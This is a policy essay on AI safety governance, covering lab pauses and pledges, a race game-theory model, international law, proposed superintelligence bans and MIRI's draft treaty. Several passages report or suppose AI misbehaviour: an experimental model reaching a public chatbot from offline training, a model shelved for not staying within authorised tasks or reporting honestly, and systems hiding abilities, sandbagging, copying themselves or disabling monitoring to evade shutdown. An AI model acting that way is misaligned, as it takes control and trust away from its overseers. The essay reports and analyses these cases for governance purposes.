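The incident behind the 25 September pause tested a much smaller rule. In August, OpenAI had said that if its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an experimental model that was supposed to train offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If a model escaping onto the internet counts as such a violation, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't, staff seem to have missed their deadline by about two hours. Outsiders could notice this only because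 OpenAI had published both the rule and the times.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to check. In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which it does not identify. The decision is strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a product for safety. But outsiders don't know where the bar is, so they couldn't tell if the company lowered it for the next model.

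The thresholds did give OpenAI a reason to tighten security on a particular date and to tell the public why, although its strictest decisions came from incidents and judgement. The mission is harder to connect to any of these decisions. OpenAI ended its 7 August announcement with a commitment to deploy models like Astra "for the benefit of all humanity", but it could have used the same words to explain why it was holding Astra back.

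### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a similar document, and it once contained a firmer promise, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Amodei explained this position most recently in a November 2026 essay. WPXI quotes him as writing that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because the benefits would be great. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop". This is still a promise to halt, but it depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, which outsiders cannot observe.

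*Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, called the new version the end of voluntary pauses. This proved too pessimistic, since OpenAI paused some of its training six months later and Anthropic itself postponed a model in November. Still, a pledge that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead won't apply when the race is close, which is when the temptation to skip safety work is greatest. In Anthropic's defence, a company that knows it would break a promise under pressure is right to stop making it, because other people might rely on it.

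### Why careful developers may hurry

Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each either hurry or wait until their safeguards are ready. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first. Finishing first is worth 100 to a developer and finishing second is worth nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both wait, 20% if one hurries and 30% if both do. Suppose for now that a catastrophe is also worth nothing, the same as finishing second. These invented numbers give the following expected values.

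| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 47.5 each | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| A hurries | A gets 80, B gets 0 | 35 each |

A does better by hurrying whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 80 by hurrying instead of 47.5, and if B hurries, A gets 35 instead of nothing. The same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and get 35 each, although both would have preferred 47.5 and a much smaller chance of disaster. Even if both had promised to wait, each would gain by breaking its promise.

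But most people who run AI companies presumably think a catastrophe would be worse than losing to a competitor. Suppose they count a catastrophe as −300.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 32.5 each | A gets −60, B gets 20 |
| A hurries | A gets 20, B gets −60 | −55 each |

Here A does better by waiting if B waits and by hurrying if B hurries. A promise to wait could therefore hold, as long as each developer is confident that the other is keeping it. With these odds, this is true whenever developers value a catastrophe at between −217 and −350. If they think it is less bad than that, they hurry whatever the other does, and if they think it is worse, they always wait.

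Developers' statements suggest something like the second table. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. The company also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". These statements are weak evidence, though, because a developer in the first table would have every reason to say the same things.

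OpenAI's clause about careless rivals and Anthropic's condition about having a lead both protect a developer from having to wait while others hurry. This makes sense for each company on its own, but if every developer has such a clause, a single careless developer can release all the others from their commitments.

### Trying to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment, and that Musk, whose company xAI is a competitor, posted "Dario is right".

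Evaluators are useful in the situation shown in the second table because they can tell each developer, and the public, whether the others are really being careful. Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI. A company that wanted to look cautious might not have volunteered that figure. Evaluators are less useful in the first table's situation, where developers would hurry even if they knew everyone else was waiting.

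On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. An auditor can make it harder for a company to break its commitments in secret, but a company that openly withdrew would lose only some of its reputation. Chinese developers have signed no similar accord, and Amodei estimates that they are only six to twelve months behind.

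In November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The standards would limit how far superintelligence could surpass people and require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

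Shared thresholds could ease the race between developers, because none would lose ground by stopping where everyone else must stop too. But developers would need to measure the same thing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more dangerous. OpenAI also left open how to enforce the limits.

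On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which gives weak support to Brundage's suggestion that companies might profit from being careful.

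Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes. He may want to start with a trial, but competition would also explain the gap. A company that waited 60 days alone could lose most of a lead of a few months, but no developer would fall behind the others if all of them had to wait. Amodei concluded that only legislation could make all developers comply. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

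## Turning the principle into law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

### Whether governments already have a duty to act

Their argument runs:

1. Many experts fear that AI could cause human extinction, and scientists have not settled whether they are right.
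2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers threats like this one as well as environmental damage.
3. It requires states to act, rather than merely allowing them to.
4. States must also protect people's lives, and human rights bodies apply precaution to that duty.
5. So states must regulate AI developers, including private companies.

The weakest claim is that precaution is a general principle of international law. Many treaties include it, such as those on climate change, the ozone layer and the sea. Some scholars conclude that it now binds every state, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend in that direction. But in 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that lawyers were still debating the question and that no international court had settled it.

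To cover AI, the principle also has to apply beyond the environment. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and food safety, and to a European Union court that extended precaution to health and consumer protection. They also cite the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who disagrees with them and thinks the principle covers only the environment in general international law. Applying the principle to AI would extend it further, and they cite no court that has done so.

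Even if the principle binds states, it may not require much, because international law supports at most the weak version. Turner and Hartzell noted that the Rio wording rules out only one excuse for inaction. The law-of-the-sea chamber was stricter, and advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but they admit that this reading does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

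The right to life is a firmer basis. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities, such as waste sites near people's homes. A state can also be responsible for harm that begins in its territory and kills people abroad, so the United States might owe the girl in Azerbaijan some protection from American laboratories. Human rights law does not impose these duties directly on the laboratories.

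These authorities still leave governments plenty of room to avoid acting. In one of the Committee's cases, islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas that threatened their homes within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered the threat even though it wasn't imminent, but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on superintelligence. Enforcement is also weakest where most of the leading laboratories are. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and the United States does not let individuals take complaints to the Committee. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as a matter of custom, but campaigners cannot get a remedy from that argument without a court to apply it.

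International law may be more useful for defending a ban than for demanding one. Suppose a government bars foreign AI models and the developers' home country complains to the WTO. In a dispute about asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government setting health policy may rely on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. So a government that restricts AI to protect life would not have to wait for scientists to agree.

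### Outcomes, capabilities and inputs

A government that wants to forbid superintelligence has to define what it is forbidding, and it can do so in three ways.

- By outcome: what the system could do to the world, such as destroying humanity.
- By capability: what the system can do in tests, such as carrying out most AI research without people.
- By inputs: what the builder uses to make it, such as computing power.

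An outcome-based definition describes what people are afraid of, which makes it good for a campaign, but it is very hard to enforce. Suppose prosecutors accuse a laboratory of building a system that could destroy humanity. The laboratory denies it, and the only conclusive test would be to run the system and see whether it does. Even the engineers may not have known what it could do. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the laboratory's lawyers would surely argue that this one is too vague. Punishing the builder afterwards is no substitute for prevention, because a ban on superintelligence may have to work every time, unlike a tax law, which still raises money if it catches most evaders.

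Nuclear agreements avoid this problem by restricting things that people can measure in advance, so nobody has to prove that a particular bomb could end civilisation. International inspectors look for missing amounts as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Exporting countries restrict sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

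For AI, the nearest equivalents are capabilities and inputs, and both are less reliable than a weight of plutonium. Nobody knows what it takes to build a superintelligence, whereas physicists know what a bomb requires. Capabilities indicate danger more directly, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sets its limits by computing power. MIRI's researchers would prefer to use capabilities, but no one can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so a laboratory can test for a dangerous ability only after the dangerous system exists.

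Developers know a model's inputs in advance, including the computing power used to train it. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission may apply the label to a model below the threshold that does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, examining models, requiring companies to withdraw them from the European market, and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

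The Act combines a precise rule with a broader standard, as the early draft of California's SB 1047 did. But crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, so a company that fulfils them may build a model of any size. The Act also doesn't cover systems that governments use only for military purposes, and as Druzin and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly address extinction.

An American proposal from March 2026 uses a cruder input. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a ban on building new AI data centres. The ban would be easy to enforce because such large building sites are hard to hide. But developers could still train more dangerous systems in existing data centres, and the ban would block new ones even if they only ran translation software.

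A fixed legal limit on computing power also becomes looser over time, and would soon permit the systems it was meant to prevent. MIRI's researchers cite evidence that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that first took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1/81 as much four years later, so lawmakers would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² to keep that system out of reach.

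### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. It has five main parts:

- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.
- A pause in the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.
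- A Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientific advisers, to monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.
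- A foreign policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed during September. The table compares Sanders and Casar's early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with their release from the day they introduced the bill, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

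| | Early summary | Release at introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Level | "match or exceed" humans | "exceeds" humans |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Modified systems | Covers a system that people could easily modify to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

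Under the early wording, the bill would permanently ban AGI as well, because a human-level system would match people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is a system that far exceeds the best people in practically all fields. But it is still broader, because it would also cover a system that is only slightly better than people in most fields. Neither version specifies whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert.

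ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also reports the "most domains" wording. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" without mentioning domains. Nobody should rely on these summaries, because a court would apply only the bill's own text, and a single word can decide whether someone goes to prison.

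Under the pause, a laboratory with excellent evidence that it could control its system might get approval for an advanced model, but under the ban it could never get approval for superintelligence. Congress could repeal the ban later, but on Steel's efficiency test it would do better to enact the proof-of-control rule from the start. Sanders doubts that people want superintelligence, because it "could act independently of human control". That is a good reason to demand strong evidence of control, but it doesn't explain why the ban should continue if someone provides that evidence.

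The duty to oversee the destruction of a superintelligence might also come too late. Druzin and colleagues explain that such a system could anticipate attempts to shut it down, hide what it can do, or copy itself across the internet. Officials could more easily destroy a less capable system that still met the bill's definition. The department would therefore do its most valuable work on earlier systems, finding and removing dangerous abilities before a developer combined them in something more powerful.

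The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A similar bill in Britain is also unlikely to pass. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes.

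### Whether the definitions would forbid GPT-6 Astra

Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra shows how differently they work. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The foundation reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working material. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

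| Definition | Would it forbid Astra? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains | Quite possibly |
| Exceeds humans across most domains | Unknown |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Unknown |
| Took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train (MIRI's limit) | Almost certainly |
| Took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train (the EU's threshold) | No, but its developer would have extra duties |

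In mathematics, Astra does far better than nearly everyone. In the puzzle games, it is clearly worse than people with the standard software around the model, and about as good with the other version. The early summary of the bill covers systems that people could easily modify to reach human level, and changing the software around a model is arguably an easy modification. Prosecutors could therefore use the 99.9% score to argue that Astra matches people in this field. They could also quote Brockman's statement that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

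The later wording requires the system to do better than people, so even a perfect score in the puzzle games would not be enough, because people can already solve all of them. Astra therefore exceeds people in one of these two fields and at best equals them in the other. Two tests can't establish what it does in "most domains", and nobody could count the domains until Congress listed them. A drafter could borrow a list of abilities from researchers, such as the one in *A Definition of AGI*, and specify a passing score and the software to use. That would be more precise, but it would give developers a strong reason to keep their systems just below the passing score in each test.

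Nobody knows whether Astra could help overthrow a government. OpenAI rates its cyber abilities as Critical, but disempowering humanity would require much more than breaking into computers. If Astra failed at a simulated takeover, its defenders would call it harmless, and its critics would say that the simulation was unrealistic or that Astra had failed on purpose.

A computing limit gives a much clearer answer. MIRI's researchers estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times their limit. Astra almost certainly took more. It is probably also above the European threshold, though outsiders often have to estimate these figures. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could quickly check whether Astra exceeds either limit, without having to decide whether it is intelligent.

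The drawback of such a clear limit is that it also covers systems hardly anyone thinks could destroy humanity. MIRI's limit would have forbidden OpenAI to train gpt-oss-120B, for example. MIRI's researchers deliberately set the limit low because they would rather stop many harmless systems than miss a dangerous one.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence by outcome, as any AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and also limits training inputs. Inspectors would never have to apply the definition, because the agreement would treat any laboratory that exceeded the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever it claimed. This is a sensible way to handle the difficulty of proving what a laboratory is trying to build.

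The limits on training are as follows.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must report it in advance, and inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and agree in writing. If a model showed worrying abilities during training, officials could order a pause. They could also authorise larger runs for specific purposes, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

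Monitoring depends on finding the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and nearly two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could therefore train a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to stay undeclared, but only very slowly. Governments would update their lists of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them.

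The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods would eventually allow people to train dangerous systems on small, unmonitored machines. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

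The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. MIRI's researchers accept that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. They presented a version of the paper without the treaty text at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

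The plan falls short of the common good principle. It would stop one company or country from controlling superintelligence, but two governments would decide when everyone else could have it. MIRI's researchers defend this as realistic, since no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and a small council can react quickly. They also allow for more members later. A drafter who wants people in other countries to have a say should write that expansion into the treaty from the start, because two governments with vetoes would have little reason to share them afterwards.

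### Objections to prohibition

The most common objection is that a country that bans superintelligence will lose the lead to a rival. MIRI's researchers largely agree, and estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about everyone else, they might gain a couple of years, so the draft agreement covers the whole world.

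Supporters of a ban add that there is no advantage in building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. This reply depends on how hard control turns out to be. If a Chinese laboratory could control its superintelligence, an American ban might leave the United States at China's mercy. If no one could, building another in America would not make anyone safer. Casar's answer, in Orlando Advocate's reprint of the release, is to seek agreements so that "no one, anywhere" builds such a system, but the American ban would not depend on getting them. The objection is therefore strong against the bill but weaker against a treaty with inspectors. A drafter could reduce the problem by writing in an immediate domestic pause and making the longer ban conditional on other countries joining.

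Even a worldwide treaty could fail if a country cheated. Because MIRI's plan lets countries keep their chips, a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since rebuilding them might take a decade, but people would lose the use of today's AI. MIRI's researchers chose to leave the chips intact and rely on other countries to react in time. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the treaty and racing against a secret project.

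The second objection concerns surveillance. Governments would have to track chips, inspect private data centres, read companies' code and question scientists about their work. A government could easily use the same powers against its critics. MIRI's researchers reply that superintelligence threatens freedom far more. They argue that on the current path, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

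The reply is persuasive about data centres but less so about researchers. Monitoring a few thousand buildings full of expensive chips is less intrusive than monitoring everyone's laptop, and the research limits are partly meant to keep governments from ever needing to monitor laptops. But a nuclear inspector can count fuel rods, while someone checking for forbidden AI research has to find out what people are thinking about and discussing. That would be a heavy burden in any country, and dangerous where scientists can't safely refuse to answer. MIRI's researchers suggest narrow powers, openness and international control as safeguards, and they call the research limits regrettable but necessary. If the limits are necessary, the law should at least list the forbidden topics and let scientists appeal to an independent court.

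Critics also object that a ban would prevent systems that could do a lot of good. The draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and let developers get permission for specialised systems. But a general system that was excellent at medical research might need the same training as one excellent at everything else. Nobody can tell in advance which useful abilities will come only from general systems, so the ban might prevent a cure for Alzheimer's even if the exemptions allowed self-driving cars.

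MIRI's researchers accept that a halt means giving up real benefits and think a 10% chance of extinction justifies it. Someone who shares that estimate and cares about future generations will probably agree. In Bostrom's basic person-affecting model, though, people facing a 10% risk would launch immediately if safety research reduced it by a tenth each year. If the research reduced the risk by half each year, they would wait about a year and a half. To defend a halt lasting decades, its supporters need to estimate a higher risk, give some weight to people not yet born, or find another way to help those who would die in the meantime.

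## Judging whether the evidence is enough to go ahead

A halt meant to be temporary needs a lifting condition, a statement of what must be true before anyone may build. The best-known one is in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is both strong buy-in from the public and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

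The early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. They signed the same statement but apparently disagree about what would satisfy it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, so on his view no evidence could lift the prohibition. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when somebody misuses them, which is a stricter standard than ordinary tools such as kitchen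 knives meet.

### Ball's objections and Tegmark's replies

In November 2025 Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* provides the transcript. Ball objected that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would cover systems people want. He gave the example of a system that has solved the great open problems in mathematics and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and didn't think it would necessarily be dangerous.

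Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. If credible experts think a system could cause serious harm, its developer would have to convince independent experts that it won't, much as a drug company does. Ball correctly remarked that this was a licensing scheme rather than a ban. The difference matters because in Tegmark's scheme the experts weigh the benefits against the harms and then decide. The public has no separate say, so a legislator who followed Tegmark's description would leave out half of the Statement's condition for lifting the ban.

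The Statement's supporters can fairly answer that one sentence doesn't have to be as precise as a statute. The institute says it published the text to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A short text does that better than a long one, because each added clause would have lost signatures. But this defence works only during the campaign. Once a government wants to enforce the prohibition, or a laboratory claims to have met the conditions, somebody has to specify what the words require.

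Ball also argued that researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in a restricted setting. A prohibition on all development would therefore forbid the research that could justify lifting it. If the government exempted one approved group, that group would have a monopoly, which Ball considers dangerous too.

This is a difficulty for anyone who reads "development" broadly. A drafter can reduce it by writing rules that grant permission in steps. Any builder could apply, using evidence from one system to get permission for a slightly more capable one. This works only if abilities grow gradually enough for evidence from each system to help predict how the next will behave.

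### Measuring scientific consensus

To measure consensus, somebody has to choose the experts, the question and the share who must agree.

Tegmark wants judges with no money at stake, but the people who know the most capable systems best usually work for the companies that would profit from them. A reasonable arrangement would let company researchers present the evidence and answer questions, but give the votes to outsiders with full access to the system. The rule should also exclude people who are paid to campaign against AI, since they have a financial interest in an unfavourable verdict.

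The question "Is superintelligence safe?" is too vague. The Statement's wording, that development "will be done safely", covers the builder's conduct as well as the method. An expert might think a method works but doubt that a company in a hurry would apply it properly. So the question should identify a particular system, its safeguards, its intended use and the highest acceptable risk.

As an example of an acceptable risk, Tegmark says a nuclear reactor's builder must calculate that the chance of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 a year. That limit would be far too loose for human extinction. With eight billion people alive, it would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction over a century. At one in a million a year, the average would be 8,000 deaths. Experts can estimate whether a system meets such a limit, but how much risk to accept is a political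 choice.

The share of experts who must agree matters as well. The Asilomar organisers kept only wordings that 90% of participants supported. On a panel of 200 experts, the same rule would let 21 dissenters block a project. A two-thirds rule would let the builder go ahead while 66 experts thought the danger too great, and it would be odd to call that a consensus. If the panel uses the stricter rule, it should require dissenters to explain what evidence is missing, so that the builder knows what to work on.

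Existing surveys don't show how many experts would put a particular system's risk below an agreed limit. In the 2023 survey of people at AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave a lower chance, but they could include people who answered 9% and presumably wouldn't call the technology safe. Researchers could adapt the method by asking each expert to estimate the risk from one specified system, then counting the estimates below the limit.

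The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the research on AI's abilities and risks. It would help prepare for such a vote by giving everyone the same summary of the evidence, but it doesn't include a vote on whether a particular system may go ahead. A panel could read the report first and then answer that question separately, so that the wish to agree on a text doesn't hide how much the members disagree.

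The disagreement is currently large. Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while Ball told Tegmark he had seen no persuasive evidence of a mechanism that would lead to extinction. Better test scores will do little to narrow the disagreement, because it is partly about whether such a mechanism exists. It would help more if each side predicted what we would see in the next generation of systems if it is right. For example, sceptics might predict that models will never try to disable their monitoring without being told to, while worried researchers might predict that they will. Either result would give one side a reason to reconsider.

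### Measuring public buy-in

When the institute launched the Statement, it published a national poll of Americans. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Robust regulation had 73% support, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

The poll doesn't support Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which he repeated in his debate with Ball. Only 5% chose the status quo, but the other 95% include people who want ordinary regulation and could include people with no opinion. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for a prohibition, and it is still a clear majority.

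In the Pro-Human AI Declaration's poll, 69% supported waiting "until proven safe", with a margin of error of about three percentage points, which suggests that most Americans favour waiting. But that condition is easy to support, because the obvious alternative is to build something unproven. People might answer differently if the question mentioned delayed medical treatments or a Chinese laboratory that might not wait.

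Both polls measure support for a halt, whereas the Statement's condition is buy-in for ending one. Some of the 64% might approve of superintelligence once scientists agreed, and others might still not want it. To find out, pollsters would have to describe an actual project, including who would control it, how people would share the gains, and how risky experts think it is. They would also have to repeat the question. Requiring 60% support in two polls a year apart, for example, would make it harder to meet the condition through a single advertising campaign.

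A national poll measures opinion in only one country. A worldwide majority isn't enough either, because Asia has nearly 60% of the world's population and could outvote everyone else combined. A drafter could require majority support in every major region as well as overall. Projects such as the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues have shown that surveying people in dozens of countries is practical. It is less clear how to count answers from countries where people can't safely disagree with their government.

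OpenAI now describes similar conditions for fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. It argues that developers should not pursue this unless it can be safe. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". NDTV Profit reported that Sam Altman similarly wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. This is close to the Statement's position, and quite a striking concession from a company that wants to build superintelligence. But an American election, a vote in Congress and a worldwide referendum would all be democratic and could give different answers.

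### What testing can prove

Experts on a panel would rely heavily on tests, so it matters how much a test can establish. Suppose a laboratory runs n independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the system really fails at a rate p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, this gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table applies this limit to a system that people use a million times a day.

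| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

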